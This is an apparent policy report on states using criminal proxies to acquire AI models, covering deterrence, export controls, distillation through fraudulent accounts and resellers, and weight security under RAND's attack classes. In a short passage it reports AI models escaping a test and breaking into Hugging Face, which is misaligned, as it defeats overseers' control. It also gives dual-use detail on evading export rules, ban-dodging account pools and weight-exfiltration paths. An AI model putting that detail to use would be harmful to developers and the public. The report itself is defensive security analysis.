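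The difficulty of proving a state's involvement is a serious obstacle to deterrence. Gekker and colleagues think the United States can usually identify the state behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. When an AI model is copied, the victim may also see nothing missing. American officials can act on secret evidence that other governments have to take on trust, or wait for public proof, which may take years.

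Acting quickly would help make the threat believable. Hakmeh and colleagues suggest that the United States, Britain, the EU, Australia, Canada and Japan set up a permanent group to prepare sanctions on known proxy networks and their suppliers before a crisis. Ministers would still have to approve each case, but officials would not have to start collecting evidence from scratch. The same group could prepare measures against brokers or computing companies that might handle a stolen model.

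A public warning could also backfire. Gekker and colleagues note that declaring AI systems to be strategic assets shows rivals how valuable they are and how worried their owners are about losing them. This objection is weaker than it was, since major intelligence services already know that frontier models are worth stealing. The danger of escalation is a stronger objection. A strict public promise might force a president to choose between a confrontation over disputed evidence and a humiliating retreat, so Gekker and colleagues want to leave the exact response vague.

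### Answering for a proxy's use of AI

A policy on theft would not cover a state that built a model itself and gave it to Tin Lantern. Governments could cover this case by announcing that anyone who knowingly supplies criminals with a powerful AI system will be held responsible for what the criminals do with it, even if the criminals choose the targets.

One precedent is the Bush Doctrine, the American policy after 2001 of holding states responsible for armed groups on their territory. Sukin and Hedgecock say it was meant partly to stop states from hiding behind those groups. A similar policy for AI could use sanctions, expulsions of diplomats and other lawful measures instead of force. It would not have to meet the strict legal test of effective control, because a government can expel another state's diplomats without a legal finding against that state.

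The rule would give states a reason to supervise their proxies. If an officer gives the gang Tin Lantern access to a model on the state's servers and the gang uses it to attack a hospital, the victim's government can demand that the officer close the account. The state can comply within minutes, so it has no excuse if the attacks continue through the same servers.

The rule could also encourage states to share model weights instead of hosted access. That would be more dangerous, because a state could never take the weights back. Hosted access leaves more evidence than a disk of weights, so a state that fears punishment might hand over the disk. Governments could threaten a heavier penalty for sharing weights, but the threat would still be weak because there would be only a tiny chance of proving that a state had shared them.

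Lowering the standard of proof would not solve this problem. Gangs can download good models or steal access to better ones, so an AI-run attack is poor evidence that a state supplied the AI. If victims punished states for such attacks, they would punish many that had supplied nothing, and a state that expected to be blamed for Tin Lantern's hacking anyway would have less reason to avoid using the gang. Victims should look for evidence that the state supplied the AI, such as an official payment for the gang's account.

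The rule also makes escalation more likely almost by definition, because moving from the proxy to its sponsor is a step up on Sukin and Hedgecock's scale. The sponsor may believe it has done nothing worse than its rivals, or its leaders may not know what one of their officers sold. A private demand to close an account or arrest the officer would give the leaders a chance to stop the attacks without admitting anything. Public sanctions could follow if they refused.

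The same rule would apply to the United States and its allies. If it made states answer for any harm done with their tools, Washington would have to answer to many victims. WannaCry used an exploit stolen from the NSA, and the criminals who infected tens of thousands of iPhones with Coruna were probably using American contractors' work. Limiting the rule to states that knowingly supply criminals would exclude these leaks, but a government that gave Tin Lantern a model could then claim that the gang had stolen it.

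One way to test a government's claim that its model was stolen is to look at what the government did next. A state that had really lost a model could warn likely victims, share what it knew about the system's behaviour and pursue the thief, as American prosecutors pursued Peter Williams for selling Trenchant's exploits. The claim would be much less believable if the state kept quiet and continued to protect the gang. But if the United States asked other governments to accept a duty to warn and help, the same duty would bind the United States, which has so far refused to accept due diligence in cyberspace as customary law.

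## Can export controls work when criminals and front companies do the buying?

Export controls can slow down a government that needs thousands of chips, or millions of answers from another country's AI model. They hinder a ransomware gang much less, because it needs few of either and already works under false names. The main American rules on AI were designed for very large users.

### What a control acts on

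An export control can apply to an item (a type of chip), a destination (Iran), an end user (a named company) or an end use (building missiles). Customs officers can inspect the item and, up to a point, check the destination. Sellers usually know the end user and end use only from what the buyer tells them, so front companies can evade controls on those two most easily.

Suppose Tin Lantern, the invented ransomware gang, registers a web-design company in Cyprus in the name of a member's cousin. The company orders 16 accelerators, enough to run the open-weight model Kimi K3. The seller sees a legal product, a permitted country, a customer with no record and a believable purpose. The accelerators can stay in Cyprus because the gang can use them over the internet.

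American law covers some front companies based on who owns them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains a rule dating from November 2023. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, wherever the company itself is located. The rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not a front company owned by someone's cousin, because it has no parent company.

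Export controls also do little to stop transfers between a state and its proxy. If an intelligence service gives a model to a gang in its own country, nothing crosses a border and no foreign licensing office learns of it. Controls have to work earlier, when the state acquires its chips or models, or when the gang buys its own.

### Chips

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The group allegedly bought the chips through a Tampa company that called itself a realtor but never dealt in property. Two shipments carried 400 A100s, an older accelerator. The authorities stopped two more, which would have included ten supercomputers containing H100s, plus 50 H200s.

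In the other, larger case, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods. Prosecutors also allege that members of the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 to 6,400 chips. Tin Lantern's 16 would be less than a third of one percent of that. Neither prosecution involved a ransomware gang, but a network that can smuggle thousands of chips could presumably supply a gang with a few.

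Prosecutions reveal only the smugglers who were caught. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a senior US official said in February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was believed to have trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. This is an accusation, and the official didn't specify how many chips were smuggled or by what route.

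In January 2026 the United States opened a legal route for some chips when it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese commercial buyers case by case. It had previously refused such sales by default. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, require the buyer to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory has to test every shipment, and the applicant has to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. The laboratory can confirm what the chips are, but it can't check whether the applicant has reported those users honestly.

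### Remote computing

Companies that rent chips abroad don't need to smuggle them. Just Security describes Chinese laboratories using clouds in third countries and carrying their training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has covered such arrangements. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls through remote access to data centres in other countries.

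The rule applies to the chips in the data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. The same applies to anyone who later transfers the chips or changes their use. The rule counts data centres that share workloads together, so operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might be diverted, but it exempts American companies there.

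"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

and the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s.

Tin Lantern's 16 H200s would come to about 2% of the threshold, and 64 would come to only 8%. The threshold makes sense for a rule about companies that train large models, but a gang that only wants to run one could rent all the computing power it needs and stay far below the threshold.

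The rule's other weak point is its "knowledge" requirement. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't escape liability just by not asking questions. But a good front company gives the supplier no reason to be suspicious. The rule will probably work better on well-known Chinese companies that rent openly than on customers who were already hiding.

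### Model weights

For a short time, the United States also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rule covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Officials also warned American cloud companies to watch for one kind of front, a foreign company's US subsidiary that trains an advanced model and then asks for the weights.

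The control never had much effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the official in charge of export controls told his staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Commerce Department justified the decision by saying the control would have held back American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The control remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

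Removing the control on model weights probably makes little difference to gangs. It didn't cover published weights, which are the easiest for gangs to get, and stealing secret weights is already a crime. The control might have given prosecutors a useful extra charge against an insider who sold weights to a foreign broker. The bigger loss is the legal duty it placed on honest companies to ask where their weights were going.

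### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was the bluntest kind of end-user control, covering every foreigner, even those living in the United States. It led the company to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The models came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

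The reported reason was Anthropic's statement that a preview of its most advanced model could independently find critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A government might reasonably want time to think before foreign intelligence services could rent such a model.

But nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. A licence requirement for foreigners does not stop a gang that has stolen an American's login. The order also left Anthropic's weaker models on sale, the ones hackers were using in the cases Anthropic disclosed in September. For those 19 days, foreign defenders lost access to two models that Anthropic had not caught any hacker using. The order may have prevented misuse of those two models, but there is no public evidence that it did.

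### Distillation through false accounts

The best evidence of how well access restrictions work involves Chinese AI companies. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but several companies there allegedly used thousands of false accounts to collect the models' answers and train their own models on them. The companies are accused of breaking Anthropic's terms of use, and no export rule forbade the access. Still, a ban on customers in China works much like an export control on end users, so the alleged evasion shows how buyers could get around such a control.

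Anthropic first described these campaigns in February 2026, when it said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, which involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic published much higher totals.

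| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | None given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

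A very large operation can look like many small customers if it uses enough accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Spread over 3,500 accounts, that is about 860 each, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which ought to look odd. But the figures in the June letter average only about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary programmer might make.

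Bans didn't end the campaign. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. If the June letter counted everything up to 5 June, more than 120 million of the 151 million exchanges came after Anthropic had measured the campaign and complained about it. Alternatively, Anthropic may have missed much of the earlier traffic and discovered it later. Both explanations suggest that Anthropic struggles to keep out a determined customer.

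The companies mostly got access through resellers. These proxy services, known as "transfer stations", open accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys, and sell access to anyone who can't buy it directly. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible link to it, which sold access to American models but not to MiniMax's own. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could learn from the model without needing an account.

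Some users reached Claude without trying to. DeepSeek secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, including one from an IT worker handling data for an agency of Russia's defence ministry. The request contained working passwords for a government database. Anthropic blocks access from Russia, but this worker, a defence contractor or someone in a similar role, was using its model through a Chinese company, and probably neither the worker nor Anthropic knew it at the time.

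On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It described their distillation as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said the companies spread requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one would see the whole pattern. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* also mentions a cheaper and simpler method, in which premium subscriptions were bought in bulk and shared among teams of developers.

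China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of protecting a monopoly, according to Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP.

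Distillation is common and often legitimate, as the ministry says, but that doesn't answer the complaint about false identities and stolen cards. The evidence of fraud comes mainly from American AI companies, which compete with the accused and want their government's help, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts against their own models, and Anthropic's allegations are detailed enough that the accused companies could dispute particular points. The basic story is probably true, though the totals depend on how Anthropic decided which accounts belonged to whom.

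The companies are commercial AI developers, and none of this makes them criminal proxies, since training a rival model is different from hacking for a state. The advisory says the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' view is that the government tacitly encouraged the campaigns without directing them.

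The companies and criminals buy from the same kind of resellers. A studio in China that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps got its access to AI models this way. Another reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, including one writing a grant application for virus research at a state-linked laboratory. A provider that sees only the reseller can't tell whether the customer is a rival developer, a fraudster or a spy. A gang could be one of the customers without knowing anyone in government.

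Distillation can also help gangs that never open an account. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on Claude's answers, and that such a model can gain dangerous hacking abilities even if few of the answers were about hacking. If the developer then publishes the weights, a gang can download them. The advisory alleges that Moonshot used American models to train Kimi K3, but Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

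### What customer checks could catch

Banks have to check who their customers are, and cloud companies and AI developers could do the same. The simplest checks would catch careless fronts, such as fifty companies that pay with the same card, a company that claims to be Dutch but logs in from Moscow, or one that rents AI chips its stated business wouldn't need. Anthropic now asks users it finds suspicious to prove their identity and bans those who don't. It also tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can close them all at once.

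Checks like these make false accounts more expensive, which hurts bulk buyers most. Suppose identity checks raise the price of a false account from $20 to $200 because the seller now needs a real person's documents. A company buying 25,000 accounts would pay $5 million instead of $500,000, while a gang buying five would pay $1,000 instead of $100, an increase that would hardly matter to it.

Screening customers is also hard because so few of them are fronts. Suppose a provider has a million business customers, 100 of them criminal fronts, and uses a check that catches 90% of fronts and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. The check would flag 90 fronts and about 10,000 honest businesses, so staff would have to investigate about 112 customers for each front they found. Most of the honest businesses flagged would be small or foreign firms with sparse records, since those look most like fronts.

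Some customers would pass any check on paper. A front company in Cyprus may be properly registered to a gang member's cousin, who has a real passport. A stolen account belongs to a customer who has already passed the checks. And once a gang has its own chips and an open-weight model, it can run the model without going through a provider that could check who is using it.

Checks on behaviour may work better, because they don't depend on who the customer claims to be. Zhipu had been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, since January 2025, but it could still use American models. It first tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they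 thought those had weaker safeguards.

The September advisory recommended that AI developers share intelligence as well as improve their own detection, because a company that tightens its safeguards alone mostly moves the problem to its least careful competitor. Sharing could also help expose front companies. A web-design firm that rents accelerators from one company and buys hacking tools through another looks more suspicious to someone who can see both transactions. But companies would have to tell each other a good deal about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

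### What happened with intrusion software

Governments have already tried to control hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members agreed to control the systems used to build, deliver and operate "intrusion software". They left out the intrusion software itself, partly so that people would not become exporters by taking an infected computer abroad.

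The controls caused problems for defenders first. When the United States proposed its version in May 2015, security researchers and companies objected that they would need licences to send details of a new flaw to a colleague or a software maker abroad. The draft covered much of defenders' daily work because they use the same knowledge and often the same tools as attackers. The United States dropped the draft and went back to the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

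The controls had some effect on companies that operated openly and had reputations to protect. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company, after leaked emails had exposed its customers. The controls had no visible effect on people who were already breaking the law. Peter Williams sold American exploits to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025, and the American rule was in force for most of that period. Russia, where Operation Zero is based, is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but China is not.

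AI makes it even harder to write a good definition, because the same model that writes an exploit can also repair the flaw. A control on "AI hacking systems" would need exemptions for defenders from the start, and it would have to be clear enough for a researcher to tell quickly whether she was allowed to warn a foreign hospital. The wording would also have to be settled in less than eight years, because exploits go out of date within months.

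### Do controls buy enough time?

The best argument for export controls is that they may slow states' AI development. Just Security cites an estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. It also reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. If chip controls account for some of that gap, they delay China's getting a powerful model that it could share with anyone.

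The controls' contribution to the gap is much less certain. American companies also had a head start and more money, and Chinese companies have got around each restriction in turn. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has argued that models built on distillation may not keep their abilities as American defences improve. He may be right, but Anthropic's count of Alibaba's traffic rose by a large factor in the months after he said so.

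Gangs now get much of their AI from open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese. If export controls held those models back, ordinary criminals would have to wait longer for more capable AI, which would be a benefit. But a proxy's connection to a state that had stolen a frontier model would become more valuable, so export controls need to be combined with good security for frontier models.

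Export controls mostly burden people who obey the rules. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, and that countries that depend on them now know they can lose access within days. Some may turn to open-weight models from China, which no American official can switch off. That would reduce Washington's influence over how those countries use AI, and it would not stop gangs from using the same models.

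Resellers look like a better target than whole countries when the buyers are criminals and front companies. Just Security proposes sanctioning the operators of proxy services as one step in a plan that begins by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. Listing companies has limits, because listed Chinese technology firms have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, and Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Resellers are easier to replace than AI laboratories, and new ones would certainly appear. But each serves many customers, so closing one cuts off fraudsters and gangs as well as the AI companies, without harming honest users in allied countries.

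## How should AI developers protect models against states that use criminals?

AI developers should prepare for gangs with state help, because these gangs are stronger attackers than most of the developers' published policies describe. In several policies, developers promise to keep out criminals and disloyal employees but promise much less against governments. Criminals and governments are no longer separate threats if a gang uses an intelligence service's exploits, or if the service buys a login the gang stole.

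As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights from its developer. But outsiders have used models through a contractor's access and through stolen keys. Those weaknesses are cheaper to fix than the ones a spy agency might exploit.

### RAND's five classes of attack

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the American research institute RAND, sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to stop each one. Anthropic and Google both refer to this scheme in their security policies.

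| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state hackers on an ordinary job | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
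| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority job | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL3, few people can reach the weights, and only through restricted software, and a thief has to defeat two independent layers of defence. SL4 requires four layers, with the most important protections moved from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight, and the weights must stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving customers. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that developing the strongest measures might take about five years.

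The levels are informed judgements, based partly on interviews with 31 experts. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views about states ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would keep everyone out to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attack.

In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that doesn't commit either company to adopting the standard.

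RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme to training methods and other know-how, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. A gang couldn't afford to train a frontier model, so it could do little with a training method, but the state behind it might be able to use one.

### What the companies promise

In May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3, one of its main security standards, required that a model be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights. The company still promises at least that much. But the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends this level when a model could replace the rare experts needed to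 invent new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate the work of top research teams.

Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic reasons that a company that held back while others carried on might fall behind, which would make the world less safe. Anthropic's plans do partly address states. They include research into unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, and logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of disloyal insiders.

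Google published its current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April. The policy introduced a standard called Security Level 2+ for models that criminals or others could badly misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the policy, describes the standard as RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The policy also lets Google accept a lower level if it protects its models at least as well as other companies protect similar ones.

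OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists measures against insiders, such as screening employees and contractors. It doesn't specify which outside attackers its other measures should stop. These other measures include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring several people to approve access, and limiting how fast anyone can query the model's parameters. OpenAI tightened its security on 7 August, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical" hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened the encryption and protection of weights and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

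Anthropic will not commit to SL4 unless its competitors do the same, and Google can settle for whatever its competitors do. Each position is defensible for one company, but if every company took such a position, none would have to act first. A company may still protect its models better than its policy requires, and it has good reason not to publish every detail of its security.

Gekker and colleagues give an economic reason to expect this. Each extra layer of security costs a company more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. If a gang uses a stolen model to shut down hospitals, the developer loses some business and its reputation suffers badly, but the hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm.

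### A gang with a state's help

Suppose Tin Lantern, the invented ransomware gang, has obtained the login of a contractor who tests models for an AI developer. The gang can't get any further by itself. An intelligence service that protects the gang hears about the login and contributes an exploit it has been saving, along with four specialists who understand how such companies store model weights. Six gang members keep the login working while the specialists do the rest of the work. After eight months and $600,000, they copy the weights.

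RAND's scheme would class Tin Lantern's operation as OC4, because a state supplies it with an exploit and protection from arrest. Its people, time and money are in line with OC3, but an OC3 attacker is either a team of outsiders that starts with no access or an insider with few resources. Tin Lantern's operation has both an insider's access and a professional team. The developer would therefore need SL4 to have a good chance of stopping it. A company that had promised only to keep out criminals could lose the model without breaking that promise.

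The budget is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the exploit, which the service paid for years ago. RAND notes that a state with existing tools and infrastructure can carry out one more attack for far less than the tools cost to develop. A gang that borrows those tools also avoids the cost of developing them.

The scheme covers states that use criminals, because it classifies operations by their resources. Names such as "cybercrime syndicates" are only examples of who might carry them out. A company makes a mistake if it shortens OC3 to "criminals" and OC4 to "states", and then decides that defending against states is not its responsibility.

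Counting every gang that is protected from arrest as OC4 would not help either. Almost every large Russian ransomware gang has some of this protection, which is one of the state resources in RAND's definition of OC4, so developers would have to treat ordinary extortionists as spies. A better test is whether the gang could plausibly get exploits, specialists or intercepted communications from an intelligence service, and most tolerated gangs probably couldn't.

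A service also has reasons to keep a gang out of such a valuable theft, since the gang might keep a copy of the weights or brag about them. It would more likely buy the login and steal the weights itself. The developer might then find traces of Tin Lantern, reset one password and close the case as an ordinary crime. In the Play ransomware case, North Korean hackers apparently entered a network months before the criminals did, but criminals could just as well get in first and hand their access to a state. After any criminal break-in near its models, a developer should therefore check who else has used the same access.

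AI is making the classes harder to apply because their head counts date from 2024, when a team's size was a rough guide to how much work it could do. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for an American national effort to reach the top level, Nevo expects AI to make attackers who have fewer resources more capable. Ten criminals with good AI agents may already be able to do some of the work that the scheme attributes to 100 specialists, although agents can't recruit an employee in person or tap a telephone network.

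### What outsiders have reached so far

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so that they could strengthen their security first. Members of a private Discord group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the incident. One member was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI.

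The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". There is no sign that anyone copied the weights, although the headline used the word "leaked". The group had hosted access, which Anthropic could end.

As far as anyone knows, no state was involved, and the group seems to have had little money and no special tools. But it had a contractor, and RAND puts insiders in OC3 even if they have few resources. The Mercor information also shows how one group's theft can help another group break in somewhere else. An intelligence service could buy the same kind of stolen data and combine it with help from its own contractor.

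David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get in, China must have done so already. We can reasonably infer from the group's success that a stronger attacker could have got in, but it isn't evidence that China did. Lindner's other point, that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access and so somebody was likely to share it, is better supported.

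Criminals have also used stolen API keys to access models, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did. A stolen key gives a gang access only to the model the victim was paying for, usually with the provider's safeguards in place, and the provider can cancel the key.

Stealing the weights would be much worse, because a thief could run the model without safeguards or supervision. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case has become public since. In 2026, the criminals whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 tried and failed to get an unreleased Claude model.

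Nevo and colleagues counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in 2023 after the company gave copies to approved researchers, so nobody had to break in.

The absence of known model thefts is only modestly reassuring. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. If an intelligence service had stolen a model in 2025 and shared it with nobody, there might be no sign of the theft yet.

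### What each measure would stop

No single measure covers both a stolen key and a bribed engineer.

| Measure | What it stops best | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the weights | Hackers coming in over the internet | An insider in the building | Slower research and new facilities |
| Limiting outgoing data | Copying a whole model over the network | A very patient thief, or someone carrying a disk | Harder to train across several sites |
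| Vetting and two-person rules | A bribed or planted employee | Two people working together | Slower work, harder hiring and less privacy |
| Short-lived keys | Use of a key long after its theft | A hacker who is still inside the customer's network | Extra work for customers |
| Staged access | Anonymous criminals using a new model | A trusted user's stolen account | Many defenders have to wait |
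| Sharing intelligence with governments | Repeat attacks, and gangs with hidden state help | A new attack that no agency has noticed | Secrecy rules and less trust from foreign customers |

**Isolation.** Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Only software that the developer has tested and digitally signed could run there. Tin Lantern could not use its contractor login to reach the weights, because the contractor's computer would have no connection to the enclave.

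A company that sells its model to the public can't isolate it like this, because customers have to send it questions. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and earns more from using the model internally than from selling it. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so SL5 might come too late even if it arrives on schedule.

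Even less drastic isolation slows research. OpenAI tightened its research systems after its own models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and in mid-August a significant number of other jobs were still waiting to meet the new standard. Monitoring the models added about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. OpenAI mainly wanted to keep its models from escaping, but many of the same barriers would also hinder a thief.

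**Limits on outgoing data.** A model's weights are enormous compared with its answers, so a developer can restrict the connection enough to make copying the weights very slow. Suppose a secret model takes up 1.56 terabytes, like Kimi K3, and the hardware around it lets out at most 1 megabit a second. Copying the weights would take

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁶ bits a second ≈ 12.5 million seconds,

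or about 144 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. At about four bytes per token, the same connection could carry roughly 31,000 tokens of answers a second, which is plenty for a research team. But a popular service that sends out 10 million tokens a second needs 320 megabits, and at that speed the weights could leave in about 11 hours.

This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about these limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely disturb legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The calculation supports the first group for internal models and the second for mass-market ones.

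The limit is less effective against criminals who act as proxies for a state. Few gangs would spend five months copying a model when the copy might fail on the last day, but an intelligence service might pay them to. A limit ten times stricter would stretch the theft to about four years, and the model would be old by then. The developer has to enforce the limit in hardware, because a hacker who controls the software could turn off a limit set there.

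Strict limits also affect training. The draft SL5 standard would require larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

**People.** The number of people with access matters as much as how carefully a company chooses them. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of selling or sharing access in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

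1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each person with access had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a model (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with 30 people, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. This rise in risk is why Lindner thought a leak of Mythos Preview was almost inevitable, and why some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to weights to a few dozen people at most. Other experts called such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable.

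Background checks reduce *p*, but they have limits. Peter Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he stole exploits from an American defence contractor, so his background presumably looked excellent. A gang can also put pressure on someone who was honest when the company hired them. Ransomware crews make money by stealing private files and threatening people, and an intelligence service could direct them to target an engineer who has debts or relatives in a country where it can reach them.

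Rules that require two people for any sensitive action therefore offer better protection. If 30 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is only about 0.04%. An intelligence service could raise that chance by trying to recruit friends or a married couple, but it would have to approach more people, and any of them might report it. Thiergart and colleagues combine such rules with five tiers of vetting, and leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government powers.

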